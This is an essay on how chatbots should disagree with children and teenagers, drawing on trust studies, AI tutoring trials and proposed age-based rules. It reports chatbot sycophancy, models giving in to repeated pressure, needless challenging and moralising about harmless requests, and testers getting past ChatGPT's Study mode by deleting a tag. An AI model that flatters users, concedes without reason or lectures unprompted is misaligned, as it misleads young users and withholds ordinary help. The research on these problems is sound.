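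When asked who knows the most, 51% of the Uppsala children chose the AI, 23% chose their parents and 26% ranked neither above the other. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said their parents knew more. Yet 82% of all the children, and 94% of the eight-year-olds, said the AI could make mistakes. This awareness doesn't help children much unless they can tell when the AI is wrong.

One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A child who thinks this way might accept a chatbot's opinion of why her friend was silent but reject its opinion of her own behavior. A chatbot that disagrees with her about a quarrel is usually giving both opinions.

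The Uppsala team measured whom children ask. Nobody disagreed with the children during the study, they never heard two conflicting answers, and the researchers had told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions. The children also had more time to get used to ChatGPT than to the phone arrangement with their parent, and they may have enjoyed ChatGPT's novelty. The researchers didn't ask them why they chose as they did. Still, an 8-year-old contradicted by a chatbot would probably think it knows more than she does, which puts it closer to a teacher's position than a classmate's.

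Older pupils may be more discerning. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils built their own chatbots and rated how far they trusted them. Middle schoolers trusted the chatbots more than was justified by their quality, which was measured with a scoring guide. High schoolers' trust was more conditional and matched quality better. The children named confidence among the things that make a chatbot trustworthy, and some cared more about whether it served its purpose than whether its answers were correct. But the age groups also had different settings, schedules and lessons, so the study doesn't show that age caused the difference in trust.

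### A friend, a teacher or something to insult

In 20 of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children formed some kind of social tie with the chatbot, treating it as a friend, a teacher, a teammate or even a parent. In ten of the studies, they responded socially even to cartoon characters such as a talking tree or an emu. Children can respond this way even when they know how the chatbot works. A child may explain that people programmed it and then ask whether it is happy. So a girl who knows that a chatbot has no opinion of her can still feel told off by it.

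Seven studies reported that children saw AI as superior to them, and a few children said its speed or accuracy made them feel "like an idiot". Feeling inferior is a bad starting point for an argument, because people learn less from disagreement when they are worrying about who is more competent.

Many children are also polite to chatbots. They say please and thank the chatbot for its time, and they value being listened to, sometimes more than the advice. Other users manipulate or verbally abuse it, to provoke an emotional response or to show who is in charge. Jayathilake and Ma call the combination a paradox and conclude that deliberate abuse appears only in adolescence. However, that conclusion rests on a single study, which used Reddit posts and interviews about users aged 13 to 17 and so can't show whether younger children do the same.

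Abuse of a chatbot that disagrees matters because the user faces no consequences for it. A boy who insults a friend for criticizing him may have to eat lunch alone, but a chatbot he insults will usually go on helping him and may even back down. Jayathilake and Ma point out that no study has examined whether abusing chatbots affects how adolescents treat people. Most of the research they reviewed covered a single session or a few short ones, usually in an educational setting, and could not have detected such an effect.

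A chatbot's opinion can also end an argument between two children. Saha and colleagues cite classroom research in which children went quiet when classmates used AI answers to dismiss them. The girl whose friend passed on her secret could similarly send the friend a screenshot in which ChatGPT calls it a betrayal. The friend would then have to argue against a judgment based only on the girl's account.

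### An opponent with nothing to lose

When a friend tells a girl "that was mean", the friend risks an argument and perhaps the friendship, so the girl can infer that her friend thinks the matter is serious enough to take that risk. A chatbot risks nothing by objecting, so she can't infer the same from it. She has to judge the reason it gives, which is good practice in evaluating arguments but tells her little about how much she has hurt anyone.

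A chatbot's concession is hard for a child to interpret. If a classmate says "fair enough, you're right", the child has probably made a good point, but a chatbot may also concede because she repeated herself. When a model gives in to pressure, she learns that repetition works. To be useful in an argument, a chatbot would have to say which of her reasons changed its answer.

The chatbot also has no feelings to hurt. A company could make it act hurt so that children could practice making up after a disagreement, but this would deceive them, and OpenAI's rules for teenagers already forbid any hint that the chatbot has feelings. Open role-play is more honest. The girl could ask the chatbot to answer as her friend might and try out an apology, though the character would be based entirely on her own account of the friend.

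In other respects a chatbot may be better to argue with than a person. It can go over the same point repeatedly without getting tired or bringing up past quarrels. A child can also change her mind without anyone else seeing, which matters at an age when many people find it painful to look foolish in front of others. Education Week (2026) cites an American Psychological Association brief suggesting that teenagers may see AI as a safer outlet for sensitive topics, and children in the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed liked that chatbots were "nonjudgmental". A chatbot that often objects could lose some of that appeal. There is evidence that young people like a listener that doesn't judge them, but much less on whether they would accept criticism from it.

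There is slight evidence that children may take disagreement better from a machine than from a parent. Erin Beneteau and colleagues studied families who used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for tasks such as setting a timer to end a child's activity. Children seemed more receptive to advice from Alexa than from their parents, probably because a machine seemed more objective. This may reduce family arguments, but it looks more like obedience than reasoning, and it involved household routines rather than moral questions.

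A chatbot can also present several viewpoints on request, such as those of the friend, a teacher and a classmate who heard the secret. But Doise and Mugny's experiments suggest that children learn less from reading such a list than from having to answer someone who holds one of those views.

### Which lessons could come from a machine

The table sets out which lessons a chatbot could plausibly teach. Every entry in the middle column is a judgment, and the right-hand column gives its basis.

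| Lesson | Could a chatbot teach it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the other side's argument | Plausibly, from about age 11 | Data on pupils who debated classmates in writing, but none with a chatbot as the opponent |
| Noticing a reason she had missed | Plausibly, from about age 4 | Data on a disagreeing puppet, whose suggestions the children may have copied |
| Sticking to a correct answer under pressure | Doubtful at ages 7 to 9 | Data on robots from Vollmer and colleagues |
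| Working out what a friend is thinking | Partly | Data showing that children ask, from the study SmarterArticles describes, but none on whether the answers help |
| Coping with another person's anger | Very little | Reasoning only |
| Repairing a friendship after hurting someone | Very little, apart from wording the apology | Reasoning only |

How to argue well is the most promising lesson for a chatbot to teach by disagreeing, because much of an argument's quality is visible in the text. If a 12-year-old ignores the strongest objection to her view, a chatbot can point this out, and she can check it herself without having to trust the chatbot or care about its feelings. Younger children are more likely to take the objection as the right answer, so the chatbot would at least have to ask them what they think of it and accept a good reply.

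Repairing a friendship depends on how the other person responds. The friend may reject a well-worded apology, or accept a clumsy one because the girl came to her house to make it. Or she may say everything is fine but stay distant for a month. The girl has to notice that, decide whether to bring it up again, and put up with not knowing whether they are still friends. A chatbot can help her think about each step, but it can't take the place of a friend who needs time.

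## Friction in schoolwork

The effects of chatbot friction are easier to study in schoolwork than in friendships, because a pupil who has learned something can solve a new problem without help. Companies already build friction into schoolwork chatbots for minors by having them offer hints and questions instead of finished answers. Researchers have tried this with thousands of pupils, and outside testers have looked at what happens when a pupil can avoid it.

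### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute math sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced it, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

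The classes differed only in how they practiced. Some used only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a version with instructions to ask for the student's work so far, give as little information as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The scores below combine the textbook group's averages with the estimated effect of each chatbot.

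| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In this trial, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hints raised practice scores by 127% and prevented nearly all of the drop in exam scores, but the students who got them did no better on the exam than those who had only their books.

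The harm probably came from copying. Students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it that question, it was right only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems similar to the ones it got wrong, but there was no clear sign of that. Today's chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school math, but students can copy correct answers just as easily.

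It is less clear why the hints produced no gain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realized the chatbot wouldn't give them answers. But students sent the hint-giving chatbot more messages than the ordinary one and spent 13% more time with it, so widespread loss of interest seems unlikely. The trial also can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of the teachers' solutions, which kept this chatbot from making mistakes.

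Students misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those who got hints overestimated how well they had done. A company that relied on students' ratings would have missed the harm.

This kind of harm may also occur outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the Turkish trial, but it covers nearly three years of ordinary use.

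### Tutors that respond to mistakes

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi tested a more conversational tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got a math question wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM asked questions to help pupils find their own mistakes, and a human tutor checked each of its messages before the pupil saw it.

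| Help after a mistake | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, since the data are also compatible with no difference. Its advantage over prewritten hints is much clearer. A tutor can respond to what the pupil tries next, rather than leaving the pupil to work out how to use a hint.

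The supervisors sent 76% of LearnLM's drafts with little or no change. When they edited or rewrote a message, the most common reason (44% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that pupils wouldn't get frustrated. One tutor recalled that when LearnLM asked pupils to explain answers they already had right, a typical reply was "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Some of these pupils might have disengaged without a person to cut the questioning short, so the results don't show how well LearnLM would do alone.

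In a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Tennessee practiced math on a platform called NUMI in March 2026. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI tutor, while the others saw a worked solution after each mistake. Separately, they required a randomly chosen half of all the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a form of friction the pupils could not skip.

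The rule made pupils without the AI tutor complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, but they got only 1.2 more right. They were 29 percentage points more likely to get three right in a row, yet did no better on a test a week later. Some may have kept guessing until they got three right by chance.

The combination of the rule and the AI tutor looked more promising. After a mistake, the tutor took the pupil through the problem step by step. Pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of them correctly answered a question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of pupils who had the rule but no tutor. That difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the equivalent question from a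 topic they hadn't practiced, which suggests the small gain came from the practice.

So making pupils continue was not enough to help them learn, and they also seemed to need help understanding what had gone wrong. But the rule did make copying less useful, because a pupil who got one answer from the AI still had to solve the next problem herself. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the goal "productive friction". With too little friction, pupils guess or use AI to get answers, and with too much, they spend the whole lesson on a few questions or give up.

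The right amount of friction may differ from pupil to pupil. Chung, Zhang and colleagues studied 770 high school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All of them had a chatbot that withheld answers until they had made a substantial effort. For half, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each next problem, based partly on the student's conversations with the chatbot. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The students with adapted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, apparently because they were more engaged. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that the students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, so it is unclear whether pupils who are behind at school would benefit as much.

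*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of the tutoring platform Medly with pupils preparing for GCSE science, exams usually taken at 16 in England. Pupils with access to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 31% of the pupils who took the first test didn't take the second, and more of those who dropped out were in the comparison group. The trial also compared the whole platform with ordinary revision, so it can't show whether friction produced the gain.

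### Struggling before the lesson

All these tutors help after pupils have been taught a topic or watched a video about it. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed a method called "productive failure", in which teachers instead start with a problem that pupils haven't yet learned to solve. For example, a teacher might show a class how many goals two soccer players scored in each of ten seasons and ask which player is more consistent, before teaching any measure of spread. The pupils, usually in small groups, come up with several incomplete solutions. The teacher then compares these with one another and with the standard method.

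The failed attempts are supposed to prepare pupils for the lesson. They remind pupils of what they already know and show them what they don't, which makes it easier to see why the standard method works. The lesson is essential, so a chatbot that refuses to give an answer and never explains it is not using productive failure.

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Pupils who tried the problem first learned more than those who had the lesson first, by 0.36 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.37 to 0.58 in studies that closely followed the principles of productive failure. However, the results favored teaching first in grades 2 to 5, and also for general skills, such as how to design a fair experiment.

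The difference by age is less certain than the overall effect. *Problem solving before instruction (PS‐I) to promote learning and motivation*, the plan for a later review, notes that age made no significant difference in Sinha and Kapur's analysis. It adds that they searched only for studies citing well-known papers on productive failure, so they may have missed others.

A separate classroom study gives some reason for caution about having younger children struggle with a problem before they are taught. In *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure*, Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues (2019) taught 228 fifth graders about equivalent fractions, giving them the problem either before or after the lesson. Children who tried the problem first understood the fractions no better than those taught first, whether they worked alone or in pairs. The teacher had compared their solutions with the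 correct one, as the method requires, so the result can't be explained by leaving out that step. Younger children may know too little to produce useful attempts, or may have more trouble noticing which features of a problem matter. For a 10-year-old, a chatbot that explains first and asks questions afterwards is at least as defensible as one that begins by withholding help.

### Study mode and the ways around it

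ChatGPT for Teens has Study Hours in addition to Study mode and the homework reminders that point students to it. A parent or the teenager sets these hours, and new chats during them start in Study mode.

OpenAI bases the design on research showing that recalling material and explaining it to oneself can help students more than rereading it. The company says its early evaluation of such tools found promising gains in performance.

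The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how easily a teenager could avoid these tools. Its testers asked ChatGPT to complete 40 assignments on each of two accounts, using a set of Pythagorean theorem problems and a history writing task. One account belonged to a supposed 13-year-old whose parent had set Study Hours, and the other to a supposed 17-year-old with no linked parent, who turned on Study mode by typing "@study".

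Even in Study mode, ChatGPT often asked how the student wanted to proceed and offered a "Show me the answer" option. The option appeared in 43% of responses on the younger account and 90% on the older one. When testers chose it, ChatGPT usually completed the assignment, though it occasionally declined. Otherwise, it typically guided them through the work.

Study Hours were also easy to leave. The feature adds "@study" to the student's messages, and deleting that tag a single time returned the chat to ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment. With Study mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, when there were no such reminders, it completed about 80% of them.

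As in the Institute's crisis tests, a change in the underlying model could explain the difference. The testers always wanted the finished assignment, so the tests show that a determined student can get past the reminder, but not how many real students would try. Some may accept the suggestion, but for those who don't, the reminder is the only friction, and they can dismiss it.

OpenAI says the answer option gives teenagers agency over how they learn. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky object that some of the new tools leave developing learners responsible for choosing between an answer and learning step by step. The Institute adds that the answer option is tempting to a teenager with an assignment due in 15 minutes. It wants OpenAI to remove the option whenever Study mode is on and to make Study Hours follow the parent's schedule.

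Respect for students' agency is a good reason to show some of them the answer. A student who has already solved a problem may just want to check her work, and the British tutors saw that further questions annoyed pupils who had finished. Agency is a weaker reason to offer a student the answer before she has tried the problem, or during hours her parent reserved for study.

Optional friction reaches some students but not all. At ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, about 60% of students did voluntary exercises based on productive failure before key lectures, according to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021). They passed the course more often than usual, but students who volunteer for extra work may be more likely to pass anyway.

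The Turkish results allow a rough estimate of how much exam scores could fall if students could switch from hints to ordinary answers. If 70% of the students with the hint-giving chatbot had switched and then scored like the ordinary chatbot's users, the average score would have been about 28 instead of 32. None of these trials compared the same tutor with and without such an option, so the real effect is unknown.

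Enforcing Study mode would also achieve less at home than in a classroom. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a staff member kept students from opening other websites, but a teenager at home can switch to another chatbot. A more promising compromise would be to show her the answer after she makes a real attempt, then give her a similar problem to solve alone. This borrows from the Turkish hints and the Tennessee rule, though none of these trials tested the combination.

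### When there is no answer key

These tutors had information that a chatbot discussing a quarrel lacks. Teachers had given the Turkish chatbot the correct solutions, and LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. If a student writes that the slope of a line is 2 when it is 2/3, the tutor can identify the error and ask a question that leads her toward the right answer. When the 14-year-old says her friend betrayed her on purpose, the chatbot has nothing comparable to check her claim against, so a series of leading questions could steer her toward a conclusion that is only a guess.

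Withholding an answer leaves a math student with work to do, but a girl who is quarreling with a friend may take it as permission to post the friend's secret.

Help with wording is closer to homework help. If the chatbot writes the girl's whole apology, she may send something better than she could have written but be no better prepared to apologize in person. The chatbot could first ask what she is sorry for and what her friend might still be angry about, then help her improve her own draft. The Turkish students' case is only an analogy, but it suggests a way to give her practice without questioning her judgment of the quarrel.

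The Tennessee result also suggests that an obstacle needs to come with useful help. If a chatbot keeps refusing to agree with a young user but gives her no reason she can use, it resembles the three-in-a-row rule without the tutor. She may rephrase her question until she gets the reply she wants, much as some pupils may have guessed until they got three in a row.

Companies should be just as wary of asking adolescents whether a challenging conversation helped them. The Turkish students misjudged their learning even with an exam on the same material, and a girl discussing a quarrel with a friend has no exam to correct her impression. Adults tend to prefer agreeable chatbots, so she could easily rate an agreeable reply above a more helpful one. It would be better to check whether she can later explain her friend's side without help, though that still wouldn't show how she treats her friend.

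The findings on productive failure are harder to apply to disagreements, because handling a disagreement is more like a general skill than a single math concept. General skills were among the exceptions where teaching first did better. If an 8-year-old asks whether it was mean to leave her cousin out of a game, a chatbot could first tell her that her cousin probably felt hurt, then ask what she could do about it tomorrow.

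## Writing age-specific rules for disagreement

Suppose a company adds the line "Challenge young users productively" to the instructions for its chatbot for minors. A 12-year-old shows the chatbot a message thanking his grandmother for a sweater. The message is fine, but the chatbot has been told to challenge him, so it asks whether he really likes the sweater or is only being polite.

A model trained on that line could easily pick up this habit. A scoring system rates how well each reply follows the instruction, and an objection is easier to recognize as a challenge than a well-judged "send it". In the *FIGS* tests, even a narrower instruction to put accuracy first made most models worse at validating users.

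OpenAI treats needless challenge as a fault. In an example from *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that starts with ethical questions breaks the rules. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* also rules out answering "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?" with a lecture about the nation's unfinished work.

The one-line instruction also doesn't account for distress. It applies equally to a girl who is annoyed with her sister and a girl who hasn't eaten for two days because she thinks she is fat. The word "productively" doesn't separate the two cases, because whether a challenge was productive depends on what the girl does afterwards, and the scoring system has no record of that.

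OpenAI similarly objects to giving a model only the goal "be helpful and safe". People disagree about what that goal requires, and a more intelligent model can't settle a disagreement about values. A goal that vague also gives the public nothing specific to criticize.

### From a goal to a rule

Besides its hard rules and overridable defaults, the Model Spec contains considerations for the model to weigh in gray areas. It also includes difficult messages, each with two sample replies, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

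OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) also offers other companies six policies for their products for teenagers, each written as a prompt that a separate model can use to classify content. The policies cover graphic violence, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI warns that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps or lead to overly broad filtering. None of the six policies covers how to disagree with a teenager. Neugnot-Cerioli's organization, everyone.AI, has drafted a policy on chatbots' behavior, but it focuses on exclusivity and overreliance.

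A company could use pairs of messages that differ in one detail to train a model to disagree well. "I'm sorry I shouted at you" is an apology, while "I'm sorry you got upset when I shouted" is closer to an excuse. The scoring system would reward the model for approving of the apology and objecting to the excuse. If half of the training messages deserve approval, a model that always objects or always approves will do badly on half of them. Compton and Nagendran list other contrasts that could be used, such as assertiveness and coercion, or strong reasoning and rationalization. People would still have to label the messages, and they might disagree about which ones deserve an objection.

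### Five questions and four responses

Before disagreeing with a minor, the model would work through five questions:

1. Is there a sign of distress or danger? If the sign is clear, the model doesn't argue. If it is unclear, the model asks a short question about it first.
2. What is the subject? A wrong date, an unkind message, an algebra problem and a belief about God need different treatment.
3. What would it cost if the user were wrong? This depends on how badly someone could get hurt, including people outside the conversation, and on whether anyone could undo the harm.
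4. How old is the user?
5. What did the user ask for? A girl who asks whether she was unfair should get an answer. A boy who wants his spelling checked shouldn't get a review of his friendships, unless the message would do serious harm.

If the user's claim or plan is sound, the model says so, names what is good about it and stops. Otherwise it has four ways to disagree, ranked from mildest to strongest. In the invented example below, a 15-year-old wants to quit the school band the night before a concert because the conductor gave his solo to someone else.

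| Response | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Ask a question | "What happens to your part tomorrow if you aren't there?" |
| Offer the other person's view | "The other players have rehearsed with you for weeks, and they didn't take your solo." |
| State a disagreement with reasons | "I think you should play tomorrow and quit afterwards if you still want to. Tonight is too late for anyone to learn your part." |
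| Decline to endorse | "I'll help you write to the conductor about the solo, but I won't say that walking out tonight is fair to the others." |

The model can sometimes state its disagreement without asking a question first. It has reason to do so the night before a concert, though a question would probably be enough if the band had a month to replace him.

If he answers that another trumpeter already knows the part, the model should say that its objection is now much weaker. If he repeats himself or gets rude, the model should keep its view without restating it in every message. He can still decide to quit once he has heard the reason.

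### What changes with age

In the table, E marks entries whose main idea has some support from research on young people of about that age, and J marks entries that rest on judgment.

| Situation | Under 13 | 13 to 15 | 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear danger or acute distress | Don't argue; ask a short safety question and send the child to an adult now (J) | Same, and name a crisis line (J) | Same as at 13 to 15 (J) |
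| Mistake about a fact | Correct it simply and show how to check (E) | Correct it and give the evidence (J) | Same, and say how strong the evidence is (J) |
| Schoolwork | Explain first, then ask questions (E) | Give hints, then the answer after a real attempt (E) | Same, but let a student who has finished check the answer (E) |
| Unkind plan that is easy to undo | Say how the other child may feel, then ask what would help (J) | Ask a question, then offer the other person's view (J) | Ask a question, and give an opinion if the user wants one (J) |
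| Plan that would seriously hurt someone | Say no, give one reason and suggest an adult (J) | Disagree with reasons, invite an answer and decline to endorse (E) | Same, with more room for counterarguments (E) |
| Contested values | Explain that people differ and suggest asking the family (J) | Set out the main views and practice arguing them on request (E) | Same, and test the user's own argument on request (J) |

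Research supports only seven of the 18 entries, and none of the studies tested a chatbot that disagreed with minors about how they had treated someone. The advice to show young children how to check a fact is based on the finding that 7- to 9-year-olds copied robots' wrong answers. The schoolwork entries draw on the comparisons of teaching first with problem solving first and on the British and Turkish tutoring trials, but nobody has tested the rule about a real attempt. Smetana's finding that teenagers generally accept parents' authority over harm to others supports giving harm as the reason for an objection. The entry on practicing arguments relies on Kuhn and Crowell's debating program.

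The division between 15 and 16 has the least support of the age divisions. Some 14-year-olds reason better about a quarrel than some 17-year-olds, and the experts in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop did not settle how to adjust protections to a young person's stage of development. The guardrails they agreed on were only for adolescents, so the rules in the under-13 column have even less support than those for older users.

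A chatbot often won't know the user's age band either. When OpenAI is unsure whether someone is under 18, it applies the under-18 settings and lets adults verify their age. A model that knows only that a user is an adolescent could follow the column for 13 to 15. A 17-year-old would lose little, because the two columns differ mainly in how readily the model gives its opinion and how hard it argues.

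### The friend's secret with and without a sign of self-harm

The 14-year-old who is about to post her friend's secret is angry and embarrassed, but her message contains no sign of danger. The subject is her conduct toward someone else. Being wrong would cost a lot, because classmates can copy the post before she deletes it, and her friend would bear most of the harm. She hasn't asked for a verdict, but she may post before the model gets through a series of gentle questions. It should therefore state its disagreement in its first reply:

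> "It's awful to find out that half the class knows something you told one person. I don't think you should post her secret, though. Once people have read it, neither of you can take it back. What did you want her to understand when she saw it?"

This reply takes her hurt seriously without calling the friend a traitor, since the model has only her side of the story. If she asks for help wording the post, the model should decline and offer to help her write to the friend instead.

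The right response depends on the facts. If she only plans to sit with other people at lunch, the model may have nothing to object to. If the secret is that someone is hurting her friend at home, a trusted adult should hear it, though the class still shouldn't. With only a rule to protect secrets, the model would get that case wrong.

Now suppose her message ends with one more sentence: "It won't matter after tonight anyway." She may mean that the friendship is over, or she may be thinking of killing herself. The model should find out before it discusses fairness:

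> "When you say it won't matter after tonight, are you thinking about hurting yourself or ending your life? Is there an adult at home with you right now?"

If she explains that she meant the friendship, the conversation can return to the secret. If she says yes or avoids the question, the model should urge her to go to that adult now, give her a crisis line number, and tell her to call emergency services if she is in immediate danger. It still shouldn't help with the post, but it should put off arguing about it. If she had written that she cut herself an hour ago, the danger would already be clear, and the model should ask how badly she is hurt.

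Both versions belong in the training data, because the right reply to one would be a serious mistake as a reply to the other. The rule also depends on the model detecting the extra sentence, and chatbots in the SAFE-Teen tests often failed to respond to such hints.

### Religion, politics and family rules

Few families would dispute that posting the secret would hurt the friend, but they disagree on the right answer when a 15-year-old asks whether God exists or which party deserves her support. A chatbot that campaigned for a party could reach millions of minors in private, while a teacher who does so in class reaches perhaps a hundred pupils, and parents can complain.

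The October 2025 Model Spec has the model describe laws, norms and cultural views on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so the model should say clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI also considers refusing to discuss a topic because it is controversial a form of agenda. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the model should make the case for taxes. A 16-year-old can therefore have a hard debate with a chatbot that isn't promoting an agenda.

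Constantin reports that the October 2026 version lets the model take a side when someone asks. A stricter default seems better for minors, who may assume that the AI knows best, as many children in the Uppsala study did. On religion and party politics, the model could argue any side as an exercise, but it would not tell a minor which side is right. This default is a judgment call, and a 17-year-old might reasonably find it evasive.

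A chatbot can stay neutral without agreeing with everything the user believes. It can avoid challenging a girl's faith and still tell her that a quotation she plans to use isn't in the Bible. In May 2026, Willison quoted an Anthropic study that found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures aren't specific to minors, but they suggest that chatbots are especially prone to flatter people on subjects where a wrong answer is hard to prove.

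A company also has to decide which questions count as contested. Whether the climate is warming and what a religion teaches about homosexuality are questions of fact, while whether to tax fuel is a political choice. A plan to mock a gay classmate concerns conduct toward another person, so the model should object whatever the user's family believes. Some parents will dislike the company's decisions, which is a good reason to publish them.

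Complaints about family rules need similar care. If a 13-year-old complains that he has to hand over his phone at nine, the model can explain why parents set such rules and help him propose a later time on weekends. It doesn't need to decide who is right. But if he says he gets no dinner after a bad grade, or isn't allowed to tell anyone that his father hits him, the model should treat the message as a sign of danger.

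The October 2025 version let other companies that build on OpenAI's models instruct them to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know. Leaving users unaware is hard to defend in a product for minors. A religious school can openly offer a chatbot that teaches its faith, but a homework app shouldn't teach a faith without telling anyone.

### What children's rights add

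The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives both parents and children a claim here. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". This means parents should leave more to a child as she becomes able to judge for herself. CRIN's *Article 14* reproduces the Convention's article on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, which uses nearly the same wording. The freedom belongs to the child, and the parents' role is to direct her in using it.

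Unga Örnar's *The Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a plain-language summary, explains that under Article 12 children who can form their own views may express them on everything that affects them. Adults must take the child's age and maturity into account when they consider those views. Humanium's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* quotes Article 13, which covers freedom of expression and allows the law to limit it to protect "the rights or reputations of others". The friend whose secret is at stake has an interest of this kind. A chatbot that declines to help with the post doesn't restrict the girl's expression in the legal sense, because she can still post it herself.

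These articles support a rule that changes with age. Parents of an 8-year-old can reasonably want a chatbot to refer questions about God to them. A 17-year-old who is considering leaving the family's religion has a much stronger claim to information, and to privacy while she decides.

The Convention doesn't require anyone to disagree with a child. Neugnot-Cerioli comes close to proposing such a requirement, arguing that adolescents need room to form views and revise them through feedback, disagreement and uncertainty, and that engineered agreement or emotional pressure can leave them less room to do so. This argument goes beyond the text of Article 14 but is a sensible way to apply it. It also counts against a chatbot that keeps arguing until a tired teenager gives in.

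The Convention binds governments, and the United States has never ratified it, so it places no direct duty on a company like OpenAI. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how the Convention applies to the digital environment, which it defines to include artificial intelligence. The 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026), a campaign letter, goes further and argues that the comment makes technology companies responsible for products that are age-appropriate by default. But a youth consultant on the comment, quoted by NetFamilyNews, said it moves toward parenting that is "more mutual than controlling". On that reading, parents and children still have some decisions to work out together.

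### Who sets the level of challenge

OpenAI's chain of authority has no separate level for parents. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Parents have control through product settings instead. In ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI fixes the safety protections, parents set Quiet Hours, and either parents or teenagers can set Study Hours. A company could use any of these three arrangements to decide who controls how a chatbot disagrees with young users.

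With a fixed default, every minor gets the same rule, including those whose parents never open the settings. A child can't turn it off when angry and about to do something cruel. But the company decides how bluntly the chatbot speaks to children from very different families, and it may misjudge what some of those families consider rude or respectful.

A setting controlled by parents could correct for that, because parents know whether their child enjoys an argument or lies awake after one. But some parents would use it to make the chatbot take their side. If a father told the chatbot to support every family decision and his daughter asked whether it is normal for him to read her diary, it might tell her to obey him. The setting would do the most harm in families where a child most needs an outside opinion.

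Letting teenagers choose how much a chatbot challenges them fits the idea of evolving capacities, and a 16-year-old who has asked for criticism may take it better. But many teenagers would probably choose flattery, as most adults did when Ibrahim and colleagues compared three styles.

It is probably best to set a fixed minimum of rules for all ages and allow some choice beyond it. Whatever the user's age, the model would correct factual mistakes, refuse to endorse plans that would seriously hurt someone, avoid arguing with users in acute distress, and never push a hidden religious or political agenda. These rules would fit at the "system" level of OpenAI's authority hierarchy, where the company can vary rules by a user's age but developers and users can't override them.

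Above that minimum, adolescents could choose how direct the chatbot is and whether it offers opinions they haven't asked for. Parents of children under 13 could make those choices for them and have the chatbot refer questions about religion back to the family. Parents of adolescents could read the rules and set study times, but they couldn't make the chatbot take their side. A 16-year-old could ask for harsh criticism of his essay or turn off unrequested opinions about his friendships. He couldn't get the chatbot to approve of sending his ex-girlfriend's private messages to the class.

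## Testing whether a chatbot follows the rules

Rules for minors help a 16-year-old only if the system estimates his age roughly correctly, the model follows the rules, and following them does him some good. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A chatbot might follow its rules for minors perfectly but mistake one minor in eight for an adult. It might also identify every user's age correctly and disagree with users exactly when the rules require it, yet leave young people no better at handling quarrels.

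### Finding out who is a minor

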